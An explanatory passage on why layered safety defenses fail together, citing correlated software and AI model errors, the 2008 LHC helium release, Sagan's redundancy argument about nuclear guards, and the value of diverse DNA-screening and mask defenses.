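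Different teams can easily make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. AI models also tend to share mistakes. In a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. If software companies, AI developers and DNA providers all come to rely on similar models for their checks, several layers of defense could miss the same flaw.

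Layers of defense can also fail together if they were all designed for the same worst case and that worst case was too mild. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel in 2008, at a rate well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis.

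Adding more of the same protection may make things worse. After the 2001 attacks, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Each new guard might be a thief, guards may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. If one guard in 10,000 is willing to steal, the chance of hiring at least one is about 1% among 100 guards and 10% among 1,000. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two.

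Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails in different situations from the others can be worth more than a better technique that fails in the same ones. A second DNA filter that uses the same list of dangers as the first will miss the same unlisted danger. A mask stockpile that protects only half of the people who need it would still help, because masks work even if nobody recognized the dangerous sequence. The filter and the stockpile can still fail together if the same government neglects both.
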